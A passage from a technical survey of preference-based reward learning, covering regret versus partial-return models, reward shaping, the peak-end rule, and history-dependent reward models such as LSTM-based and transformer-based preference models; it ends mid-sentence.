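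The comparisons do not separate the two roles either. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a comparison gives information about each segment's total reward but only partly determines how that reward is split between steps. Suppose a two-step clip shows a robot reaching for a cup and then grasping it. Rewards of 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0 all give the same total. Comparisons with clips that contain only one of the steps will narrow the possible splits, but a limited set of comparisons will not determine the split everywhere. Moving reward from the grasp to the reach is the same as giving a potential to the state between them. A policy trained on the result may learn faster or slower for reasons unrelated to what people want.

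Shaping still affects the comparisons, however, because its terms cancel within a segment except for the potentials at the two ends. Suppose clip A takes the grid robot from five steps away from the goal to three, and clip B takes it from three steps away to four and back to three. Neither clip reaches the goal, so under the original reward both total zero and the formula predicts a 50% chance that a viewer prefers A. With minus the distance to the goal as the shaping potential, A totals 2 and B totals 0, and the predicted chance rises to 88%, though the best policies are the same under both rewards. If viewers like to see progress, the fitted reward model will assign reward to progress at each step, even if they ultimately care only about reaching the goal.

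Conversely, two rewards can predict exactly the same choices but have different best policies. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes it +1 per step. The total for every three-step clip rises by 6, so the predicted choices between clips stay the same, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. These choices don't determine the zero point of a learned reward, which matters when the policy can affect when an episode ends. It doesn't matter when every episode has the same length, which may be one reason researchers so often fix the length.

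### The regret model

Knox and colleagues think that the plain sum of rewards also misdescribes how people choose. In the task that gives a reward of −1 per step, a clip of the agent taking two steps towards the goal has the same partial return, −2, as a clip of it taking two steps away. The usual model therefore predicts indifference, though most viewers would surely prefer the first clip.

Their alternative is that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

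regret(A) = V\*(start of A) − [R(A) + V\*(end of A)]

where R(A) is the partial return under the true reward. The clip that heads for the goal has a regret of 0. The other clip costs two steps and leaves the agent two steps further away, so its regret is 4. The new model is the Bradley-Terry formula with minus the regret in place of the partial return:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(−regret(A)) / (exp(−regret(A)) + exp(−regret(B)))

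It gives a 98% chance that a viewer prefers the clip that heads for the goal.

When the results of actions depend partly on chance, the regret of one step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a). The negative of this regret is the optimal advantage, A\*(s, a), which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Regret therefore measures the quality of decisions rather than outcomes, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins. The regret model still uses a sum over steps, but it assumes that people add up regret instead of reward. It is not history-dependent, because the advantage of a step depends only on the current state and action.

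Knox and colleagues proved that preferences of this kind are identifiable, meaning that an unlimited set of them, covering every possible pair of segments, is enough to recover the best policies. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the segment contains only best actions. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are best in each state, and any reward that reproduces the whole ranking has the same best policies.

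Partial return has no such guarantee. In one of their counterexamples, an agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who always picks the higher partial return ranks the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss, so the choices do not reveal whether to gamble. If the choices were somewhat random, their frequencies would carry information about the size of the rewards. But randomness does not solve the problem of the missing zero point. It also doesn't help with the discount factor, which can affect which policy is best but drops out of the formula when each segment is a single step.

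Identifiability concerns what could be learned from perfect data if people followed the model. To find out whether they do, Knox and colleagues taught people to play a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and then asked them to compare short segments of play. After dropping people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The cross-entropy loss on held-out choices was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the segment that ended in a better position relative to where it began.

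The improvement is modest. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the chosen segment a probability of about 57% on a typical comparison, against 54% for partial return, so both models left much of the variation in people's choices unexplained. The researchers had also taught the players the true reward, whereas raters of chatbot answers have no such common standard. With small sets of preferences, the regret model more often produced near-optimal policies. With large sets, both models always did, though the regret model's policies usually performed slightly better. But the regret model is harder to fit, because V\* depends on the reward being learned and so changes with every update.

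### When the learned reward is really an advantage

Most developers still use the partial-return model. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if people actually judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both predict choices from a sum of some quantity over the steps of a segment, so a network fitted to the choices will approximate whichever quantity people used. If people judge by regret, what the developer calls a reward model approximates the optimal advantage.

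Using the optimal advantage as a reward turns out to be a case of potential-based shaping. Set Φ = V\* in the formula of Ng and colleagues, and the shaped reward for a step is

r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

Averaged over the possible next states, the first two terms equal Q\*(s, a), so the whole expression is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), the optimal advantage. The potential used here, V\*(s), is the ideal one, which designers can normally only estimate. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, and the best action in every state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

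Knox and colleagues tested the effect on learning speed in 100 small simulated environments, using advantages learned from 100,000 noiseless synthetic comparisons. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q\* by trial and error, learned faster from these approximate advantages than from the true reward, and faster still from exact ones. Knox and colleagues suggest this explains why training with the partial-return model works so well even though the model describes people poorly. This explanation does not cover Christiano and colleagues' finding that a learned reward trained better policies than the true one, because the simulated labels in that case came from partial returns, not regret.

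The guarantee holds only if the learned advantage of the best action is exactly zero in every state, and comparisons do not ensure that. In the grid task, where each step has a reward of −1, the advantage of a step towards the goal is 0 and that of a step away is −2, so a four-step lap totals −4. A network whose estimates are all 1.1 too high fits comparisons of equal-length clips just as well, but it gives the lap a total of +0.4. A policy trained to maximise the sum will then circle for ever, like the bicycle. A policy that picks the highest-scoring action in each state is unaffected, because the error is the same for all actions.

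Knox and colleagues found that loops accounted for nearly all the damage. A policy trained on the learned advantage avoids ending the task if any loop has a positive total, and seeks to end it if every loop has a negative total. Seeking to end the task is harmful when the best behaviour is to carry on. They compared maximising the sum with picking the highest-scoring action in 1,080 runs. The two methods performed differently in only 75, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which performed better.

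As a precaution, they suggest including clips that run past the end of an episode, with the reward for staying in the finished state fixed at zero, so that the comparisons have a zero point. In their tests, this moved the best action's score closer to zero but not all the way. They advise against forcing it to zero by subtracting the highest score in each state, because that could change the best policy if people actually judge by partial return.

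An advantage also goes out of date more easily than a reward, because V\* depends on how the environment works as well as on what people want. If someone opens a new door in the grid, "10 for reaching the goal" is still correct, but advantages learned when the door was shut may now favour the longer route. A trainer who plans to reuse a reward model in a changed environment needs to know whether it contains rewards or advantages.

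Reading the score as an advantage also fits chatbots. Developers usually train a model to maximise the score of its current reply, without counting later turns. This is odd if the score is a reward, which should be summed over the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's effect on later turns, so maximising it one turn at a time is correct. The code is the same under both readings. Knox and colleagues offer this as a more consistent account of existing practice, but they did not test whether people who rate chatbots judge by regret.

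### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Potential-based shaping does little when the whole episode is a single response. Every response to a prompt starts from the same state and ends the episode, so the shaping term is the same for all of them and does not change how their rewards compare. But errors in a reward model can speed up or slow down the training of a language model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows this and classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they affect the increase in true reward during training.

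Their analysis concerns policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The policy holds a number for each possible output, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. In the simplest case, where outputs have no features in common, the logit of an output grows at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Training makes an output with a below-average reward less probable. If a bad answer that should get −0.5 gets −0.9 instead, the error is benign, because the answer becomes less probable either way. An error on a very improbable output is also benign, at least for a while, because the output's probability scales the effect of its reward on training.

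Errors in the proxy reward can be beneficial because a likely, mediocre output can keep the policy from learning a rare, excellent one. In their simulations, Shang and colleagues gave the best output a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Suppose the policy starts with a 1% probability of producing the best output, 30% for the mediocre one and 69% for the rest. The average reward is −0.44, so the best output's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre output's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. Soon the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time and the average reward approaches 0.8. The best output's reward is then only about 0.2 above average, so its logit grows very slowly. Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. Its logit falls slightly, the best output's logit grows at 0.020, and the policy learns the best output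 without first settling on the mediocre one.

Shang and colleagues proved that training on the true reward can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best output is rare enough at the start. If that output has initial probability p, training on the true reward takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) time, while the faster route takes at most on the order of 1/p. Ignoring constants, though, these bounds differ by a factor of only about three when p is one in a million.

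The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one, so that the policy learns to produce the bad output. A bad output with a middling score can also do harm if it is common at the start of training, because the policy may keep producing it for a long time.

Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of comparisons it ranks correctly, and it does not reflect these differences. Shang and colleagues tried a version that does not penalise a misranking when the rejected outputs score below the policy's average. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model as the gold standard. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in gold reward better than accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These results, like the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues,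 count against choosing a reward model by accuracy alone.

### Speed or destination

The categories of Shang and colleagues do not match the division between shaping and specification. In their example of a beneficial error, the best output has the highest score under both rewards, so the error counts as shaping. Some harmful errors count as shaping too. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. Giving half marks for each constraint does not change which responses are best, since only a response that satisfies both gets full marks. But when one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one. It could then learn both if it was rewarded only for satisfying both. In other cases half marks worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, because the policy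 rarely or never received it.

The trainer needs to find out whether an error in a learned reward changes only how fast the policy learns or also what it eventually learns. Comparing two policies after the same number of training steps does not answer this, because the faster learner will be ahead even if both would eventually learn the same thing. A better test is to train both until their gold scores level off or begin to fall. If they reach the same level at different times, the rewards differed in how fast the policies learned from them.

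If the levels differ, one policy may have stalled during training, or the rewards may favour different behaviour. A further run can help separate these explanations by taking a policy that already has a high gold score and continuing to train it on the learned reward. If its gold score holds, the reward is at least compatible with good behaviour, and the original policy probably got stuck. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, worse behaviour scores higher under the learned reward. This is a specification error, which better shaping will not remove.

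History-dependent rewards need the same test, because there are signs that they are better shaped.

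## Finding out whether people judge by history

A Markovian reward can misdescribe people's judgments for three reasons. The task may depend on order, as when someone must fetch a key before a treasure counts. The judges may see facts that the recorded state omits. Or the cause may be the judges' psychology, if something early in a clip changes how they feel about the rest. A trainer needs to know which reason applies, because missing facts belong in the state, but the trainer may want to keep quirks of memory out of the reward.

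Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, built simulated tasks in which an agent moves around a flat area with a treasure zone and the state records only the agent's position. In one task, the treasure pays nothing until the agent has visited a key zone. In another, the treasure zone slides from side to side, which anyone watching could see but the state does not record. One formula covers both:

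return = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_(t+1)), where h_(t+1) = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

Here h is a hidden state, a running summary of the past that the rule δ updates at every step. It can represent possession of the key, the position of the sliding zone, or a viewer's mood, so a good fit to this formula does not show which of the three produced the judgments. Because a program generated the labels, these experiments show how history dependence makes a Markovian model fail, but not how often this happens with real judges.

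### The key-zone example

In a simplified version of the key task, each step in the treasure zone is worth 1 if the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. The trainer has four trajectories, each labelled with its true return.

| Steps in key zone | Steps in treasure zone | True return | Return under the best Markovian fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
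| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Markovian reward can only pay a fixed amount a for each step in the key zone and b for each step in the treasure zone. The least-squares fit minimises

(a + 10b − 10)² + (10b)² + a²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2a + 10b = 10 and 10a + 200b = 100, so a = 3.33 and b = 0.33. The fit assigns part of the treasure's value to the key zone. Because the agent spent only one step there, that step gets ten times the reward of a treasure step. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to comparisons of the same four trajectories gives the same ratio.

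Suppose a policy trained on this reward acts for 20 steps, ignoring travel time. Staying in the key zone throughout earns a proxy reward of 66.7 and a true return of 0. The right plan, one step in the key zone and 19 in the treasure zone, earns a proxy reward of 9.7 and a true return of 19. Yet the fitted reward ranks the successful trajectory above the three failures, so it would get a perfect score for ranking accuracy on those pairs.

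Christiano and colleagues fixed their Pong policy by collecting comparisons throughout training, but that would not be enough here. If the trainer adds the exploit to the data, as 20 steps in the key zone with a return of 0, the fitted values become a = 0.01 and b = 0.50. The policy's best plan is then to skip the key and go straight to the treasure, which earns a proxy reward of 9.99, compared with 9.50 for the right plan. The true return is still 0. No values of a and b make the right plan score higher than both alternatives. It earns a + 19b, which is less than the 20a from staying in the key zone if a is larger, and less than the 20b from going straight to the treasure if b is larger. If a and b are equal, all three plans tie.

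Adding a "has key" flag to the state removes the error. A reward of 1 for a treasure step with the flag on, and 0 for everything else, fits all four trajectories exactly and makes the correct plan optimal. The policy also needs the flag as an input, because the right direction from a point between the zones depends on it. If the right flag is unknown, a network may be able to learn one from the labels.

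### What rewards can and cannot express

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, automated the construction of such flags. They wrote rewards in a logic about the past, with operators such as "once" and "since". In this logic, the key task gives a reward when the agent is in the treasure zone now and was once in the key zone. Checking "once" needs only one bit of memory, because the condition holds now if the agent is in the key zone now or if the condition held one step ago. Their algorithm breaks down every part of a formula in this way and adds the facts it needs to the state. The enlarged problem has a Markovian reward, so standard methods can solve it, and its best policies are also best for the original problem.

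The wording of the formula still matters. In the running example, a robot should deliver coffee only on request. If the formula rewards every delivery after a request, the robot can keep earning the reward by bringing cup after cup to someone who asked once. Rewarding only the first delivery since the request avoids this. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) notes that if the state does not record requests, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much coffee costs to make. According to the same paper, a larger state can make the reward Markovian in all but pathological cases, but it is hard to know what to add.

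Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markovian reward can express some tasks if the definition of the state is fixed. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The only acceptable policies are the four that always go left, always go right, always go up or always go down, but the reward for moving up from a square cannot depend on whether the previous move was also up.

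A smaller example shows why a Markovian reward can't capture such tasks. An agent passes through two states, choosing one of two actions in each, and should use each action exactly once. The acceptable policies are action 1 then action 2, and action 2 then action 1. A Markovian reward that makes both policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state. Using the same action twice is then also optimal, even though the task forbids it.

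Abel and colleagues also give a test for whether a suitable Markovian reward exists. The user lists the acceptable policies, and the algorithm computes how often each of them, and each policy that differs from one of them by a single action, visits each state. A linear program then looks for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same return and the altered ones less. If it finds no such reward, no suitable Markovian reward exists. In small random environments, some tasks failed this test under nearly every setting they tried, so the failures are not confined to contrived cases. But the test needs a small, fully known environment, and nobody can list the acceptable policies of a chatbot. A reward found this way may also fail to transfer, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

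Even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot express every sensible goal. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study the Direct Preference Process. Its goal is a ranking of probability distributions over whole trajectories, and no reward is required. They prove that a best policy exists if the ranking compares every pair of distributions, contains no cycles and is consistent. Consistency means that if B is at least as good as A, mixing each with the same third distribution in the same proportions leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's.

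These conditions are weaker than the ones that guarantee a reward function. Suppose a person ranks plans by safety and uses speed only to break ties. Adding up rewards requires an exchange rate between safety and speed, and at any rate, some gain in speed will outweigh a small enough loss of safety. So no reward function can reproduce the whole ranking, even though a best policy exists. This matters less in practice, because in a given environment with finitely many policies, a large enough weight on safety will still pick out a policy that is best under the tie-breaking rule.

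Without consistency, there may be no best policy. In one counterexample, the ranking at the start favours taking a certain action as rarely as possible, but after a particular first step it favours taking that action as often as possible, so no policy is best from both points of view. A trainer who collects judgments at different stages of a task could run into the same conflict.

### The peak-end rule

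The best-known evidence that people do not judge an experience by adding up its moments comes from experiments on pain. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) describe summation over time as an appealingly simple model of how people evaluate an experience. It obeys what they call temporal monotonicity, the rule that adding a painful moment always makes an episode worse. The partial-return model makes the same assumption about clips.

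Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would break this rule in a real choice. In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials and the hand used, then had the students choose which trial to repeat.

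Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. The choice depended on whether students felt the ending as milder. Among the 21 whose reported discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a replication without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little influence on their choice.

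According to the peak-end rule, people judge an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore its length. In an earlier study, people rated episodes that others had supposedly gone through, described by discomfort scores at five-minute intervals. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has more total discomfort (19 against 15) but a lower average of peak and end (6 against 8), so the peak-end rule predicts their judgment and the total does not. This study is closer to rating an AI system than the cold-water experiment is, because people were judging someone else's experience. In a study of colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes, doctors' and nurses' assessments of each patient's discomfort also followed the peak and end rather than the duration.

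Several findings limit how far the rule extends. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that average discomfort during a demanding mental task helped predict people's later ratings, as did the peak and the end, but total discomfort did not. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews evidence that the effect is weaker for everyday episodes and when people give their ratings weeks later. When people in three national samples rated a whole day, the duration-weighted average of its moments predicted their ratings best, and how the day ended hardly mattered. People who compare clips answer at once, so delay should not weaken the effect, but most clips of a simulated robot are short and dull, so it may still be weak. The rule is therefore a reason to test these judgments for history dependence, but only weak evidence that they depend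 on history.

The way clips are presented may also affect people's judgements. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) notes that when people watch one clip after another, the first can anchor their judgement of the second. Its experiments showed the two videos side by side to avoid this, and in the hope of also reducing the peak-end effect somewhat.

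Some researchers already build the peak-end rule into their models. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) studies people who step in to correct a robot. It cites the rule as the motivation for one of its two hypotheses, that the perceived value of the robot's behaviour rises to a peak and then falls until the person intervenes. This is a loose use of the rule, which concerns how people look back on a finished episode.

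### Whether to copy the bias

A history-dependent reward can reproduce the peak-end rule exactly, for example by giving the average of the peak and end values as the reward at the last step. Suppose a trainer does this for a care robot whose patients rate their discomfort. An episode with discomfort levels of 2, 5 and 8 scores −8. If the robot adds a stretch at level 1, the score improves to −4.5, although total discomfort rises from 15 to 16. The reward model predicts the patients' ratings perfectly, so it has no model error, but the judgment error remains and the policy learns to prolong unpleasant procedures. A gold reward based on the same patients' ratings would not reveal the problem.

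Whether this is an error depends on which preference should have authority. Kahneman and colleagues call their students' choice a mistake. They doubt that any student would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if someone had offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. But they also point out that patients who have experienced both versions of a procedure would tend to choose the longer one, and people usually respect choices based on experience. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain when this would make it end more gently. A policy trained on a reward model that accurately reproduced the ratings would prolong the pain whenever doing so raised the score.

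A trainer who regards the effect as a bias can put it in the preference model and leave it out of the reward. The trainer would assume that people weight the peak and the end heavily when they compare clips, infer from their choices how bad each moment was, and train the policy on the plain sum of those values. This works only if the assumed weighting is right, and the comparisons alone cannot show whether a heavy weight on the ending reflects a bias or a real concern with how things turn out. One way to find out is to ask the dry-towel question, in which the trainer shows people the shorter clip and asks whether they would want the robot to add the extra stretch.

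### What judges believe about the agent

People may also judge an action by what they expect the agent to do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. The regret model assumes people compare each action with the best possible behaviour. The belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues instead assumes people judge an action by the advantage it would have if the agent behaved as well as they believe it can.

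A wrong belief can produce a bad policy. In the simplest setting, with noiseless comparisons of single steps, the researchers proved that if a judge's estimate of one action's value is off by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in return. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the error.

They also trained agents on a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs, using synthetic judges who held different beliefs about how often the agent moved at random. When the agent never moved at random, judges with the correct belief produced an average return of 7.92, while judges who expected 30% random moves produced 1.71. When the agent moved at random half the time, the correct belief produced −7.36, and the belief that it never did produced −8.45. The correct belief produced the highest return at three of the four levels of randomness tested. The exception was 10%, where judges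 who assumed no random moves produced a return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for judges with the correct belief.

To test real people, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded inattentive participants and balanced the groups. Those who saw the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

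Viewers saw the videos before the comparisons, but a similar effect could occur within a clip. A viewer who sees a robot stumble early on may trust it less and so dislike a risky move later. This history dependence would be reasonable, but it would go out of date as the robot improved, so comparisons from early in training could make the later policy too cautious. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges representative samples of the current policy's behaviour before they compare clips; showing only its successes would manipulate them.

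### A test for order

The regret model already explains why people in Knox and colleagues' study preferred clips that end in a better position, so this preference is not evidence that people judge by history. A cleaner test compares clips that differ only in the order of events.

Suppose a delivery robot drives round a loop, past a parcel and a puddle, back to its starting point. In one clip it picks up the parcel and then drives through the puddle. In the other it goes the opposite way and reaches the puddle first. Both clips have the same total reward and the same start and end states. If the robot's actions have predictable results, the regret is the same too, so both models predict that viewers will split evenly. If viewers consistently prefer one direction, the order matters to them.

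The trainer can then look for the reason. Viewers may prefer the puddle first because they think the parcel would otherwise get wet. In that case, adding the parcel's wetness to the state should explain the preference, and swapping the parcel for something waterproof should make it disappear. If the preference persists, viewers may like clips that end well. Showing both routes as lines on a still map should weaken that preference, because there is no ending to watch. Viewers' beliefs about the robot's skill could still affect their choices, so they should all see the same examples of its driving beforehand.

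### Changing the judgments to fit the model

Instead of building a richer preference model, researchers can try to get people to judge in the way a simple model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tried this with a delivery game on a grid in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught participants the true reward, which let the researchers check how well people's choices fitted each model and how good the resulting policies were. Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities before comparing clips. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes (for partial return) or better decision-making (for regret).

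| Change | Target model | People per group (changed / control) | Significantly better fit to target? | Near-optimal policies more often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity shown on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, less often |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
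| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9 / 9 | No, slight shift | Yes |

The results for policies come from comparing performance curves by eye, and most groups were small. Showing the quantity on screen is also impossible in practice, because it requires knowing the true reward. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider luck in the outcome as well as the quality of the decisions. The only significant shift was an unintended one towards the regret model.

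People who learned to judge by partial return made choices that fitted the partial-return model better, but those choices trained worse policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial returns not always identifying the best policy. A model can therefore fit people's judgments closely and still train a poor policy if it omits information needed to find the best one. Training people to calculate regret did not carry over to a new game, and the researchers suspect that people were tired from learning the calculation and then the game. Even so, untrained people's choices in the new game fitted the regret model better than trained people's choices fitted the partial-return model.

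None of these experiments tried to remove the peak-end effect, and all the target models are Markovian. Training people to count every moment equally might help when history dependence comes from a quirk of memory. It would do harm in the key task, because judges who scored each position separately could no longer report that the treasure counts only after the key.

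## Building a preference model that takes history into account

When judgments depend on earlier events, a trainer can give the reward model information about earlier steps. Early and colleagues did this with a hidden state that the model updates at every step. Kim and colleagues used a transformer, which can draw on all the earlier steps directly. A policy that cannot see the past can make only limited use of either reward, so the policy usually needs information about the past too.

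### A reward model with a hidden state

Early and colleagues turned their hidden-state formula into a model that scores a trajectory in four steps:

1. Set the hidden state, h, to a fixed starting value.
2. Update h from its old value and the current state and action.
3. Compute the reward from the state, the action and the new h.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the trajectory ends, then add up the rewards.

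The labels are total scores for whole trajectories. Nobody labels single steps or specifies what h should contain. Fitting adjusts the starting value, the update rule and the reward rule together to minimise

Σ (labelled total − sum of predicted rewards)²

where the outer sum runs over the trajectories. An error in a predicted total changes the rule for the step rewards and, through it, the rule that updates h. In the key task, for example, the error shrinks once h takes different values in trajectories that visited the key zone and trajectories that did not.

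The update rule is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old hidden state to keep. Early and colleagues tried three ways of getting rewards from it. The simplest predicts the total from the final hidden state, and defines each step's reward as the change in the predicted total since the previous step. This version often predicted totals well, but its step rewards could be very inaccurate because it was fitted only to the totals of complete trajectories. In a task where the true rewards are −1, 0 and 1, the mean squared error of its step rewards was 101.8.

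The next version outputs a reward at every step and sums them, so fitting adjusts the step rewards directly. The last version also feeds the current state and action into the layers that compute the reward, so h only has to store the past. Its step-reward error in the same task was 0.073. A trainer should check the step rewards as well as the predicted totals, because the policy trains on the step rewards.

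### Five tasks with synthetic labels

Four of the five test tasks, including the key task, take place in the flat area with the treasure zone and last 100 steps. The fifth adapts Lunar Lander, a standard simulation of a landing craft. The table compares a Markovian model with the last of the three recurrent versions.

| Task | What the reward depends on | Error in totals, Markovian | Error in totals, recurrent |
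|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Treasure costs 1 per step until step 50, then pays 1 | 130.8 | 0.605 |
| Moving | The treasure zone slides left and right | 22.24 | 5.307 |
| Key | Treasure pays only after a visit to the key zone | 7.764 | 0.391 |
| Charger | Treasure pays more the longer the agent has charged | 7.783 | 0.125 |
| Lunar Lander | The craft must spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off and hover | 2.297 | 0.501 |

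The errors are mean squared errors on test trajectories. For the Timer task, where totals can range from −50 to 50, they correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 0.8. The researchers also ran a control with a switch that determines whether other values count. The Markovian model worked when the data recorded the switch's position but failed when the data recorded only when someone pressed it, so the missing information caused the failure.

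The labels were synthetic, and several design choices made learning easier for the recurrent model. The researchers limited h to two numbers because they knew two were enough. For the four small tasks, they generated trajectories from random actions and kept 5,000 per task, with limits on how many could share the same outcome. In half of the trajectories they kept for the key task, the agent collected the key and then reached the treasure. A trainer who did not already suspect that the key mattered would have no reason to balance the data this way. In Lunar Lander, the trajectories came from agents trained on the true reward, and the researchers reported only the best five of ten models. Many of the others had stalled at an error of about 2.1, hardly better than the Markovian model.

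Early and colleagues imitated unreliable judges by swapping labels between trajectories in the four small tasks. On every measure except the step rewards in Timer, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the recurrent model did as badly as the Markovian model with perfect labels. This suggests that the method tolerates careless mistakes. The experiment does not test a bias that all the judges share, which the model would learn as part of the reward. Early and colleagues also note that people find exact totals harder to give than comparisons, and that a real project would have far fewer labels.

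To see what a model had learned, the researchers wrote test trajectories by hand and watched how the hidden state h changed. In the Charger task, the agent has to decide when to stop charging. The trajectory with the best timing had a true return of 44.2, compared with 33.6 for one that left too early and 30.0 for one that stayed too long. The learned hidden state tracked the charge level in these tests, including one in which the agent went in and out of the charging zone. This check works only if the trainer has some idea of what the hidden state should represent.

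### Handing the hidden state to the policy

At each step of policy training, the learned model updates h, adds it to the state that the policy sees, and computes the reward. Including h in the state makes the reward Markovian again, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy.

Early and colleagues compared the resulting policies with two others trained on the true reward. One was given the true hidden state. The other was given only the ordinary state, and it did poorly. Policies that used the learned reward and learned hidden state performed nearly as well as the first, and they beat it on Timer and Lunar Lander. The researchers suggest that the learned hidden states were easier for the policy to use, and that some errors in the learned reward may have helped, because the reward looked "better shaped than the ground truth".

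Input scaling offers a more mundane explanation. According to the paper's appendix, the true hidden state in Timer and Lunar Lander is a step counter that can reach 100 and 50 respectively. In the other three tasks, its values stay between −1 and 1, as the values of an LSTM's hidden state always do. Neural networks often learn more slowly from large, unscaled inputs, so the policies given the true counter may have been at a disadvantage unrelated to the reward. Either way, these results, like the robot results of Christiano and colleagues, are evidence that learning was easier, not that the reward was better specified.

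Early and colleagues' method requires that the hidden state not affect what happens in the environment. A key that only makes the treasure count meets this condition. If the key also opened a door, the agent's possible movements would depend on the past too, and a hidden state learned from scores might omit information needed to predict where the agent's actions lead.

### The Preference Transformer

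Kim and colleagues fitted their model to comparisons, with segments of 100 steps that played as three-second clips. It replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted one:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σ w_t(A) r_t(A)) / [exp(Σ w_t(A) r_t(A)) + exp(Σ w_t(B) r_t(B))]

The reward r_t depends on everything in the segment up to step t, while the weight w_t depends on the whole segment, including what comes after step t. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, the model reduces to the standard formula.

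The network computes the two quantities as follows:

1. A causal transformer reads the states and actions and produces a summary for each step. "Causal" means that the summary for step t cannot draw on later steps.
2. A second layer, the preference attention layer, turns each summary into a single number, r_t, and two vectors, a query q_t and a key k_t.
3. For each step i, the layer compares q_i with the keys of all the steps and converts the results into shares of attention that add up to 1.
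4. The weight of step t is the average share it receives.

For a segment of H steps, the weight is

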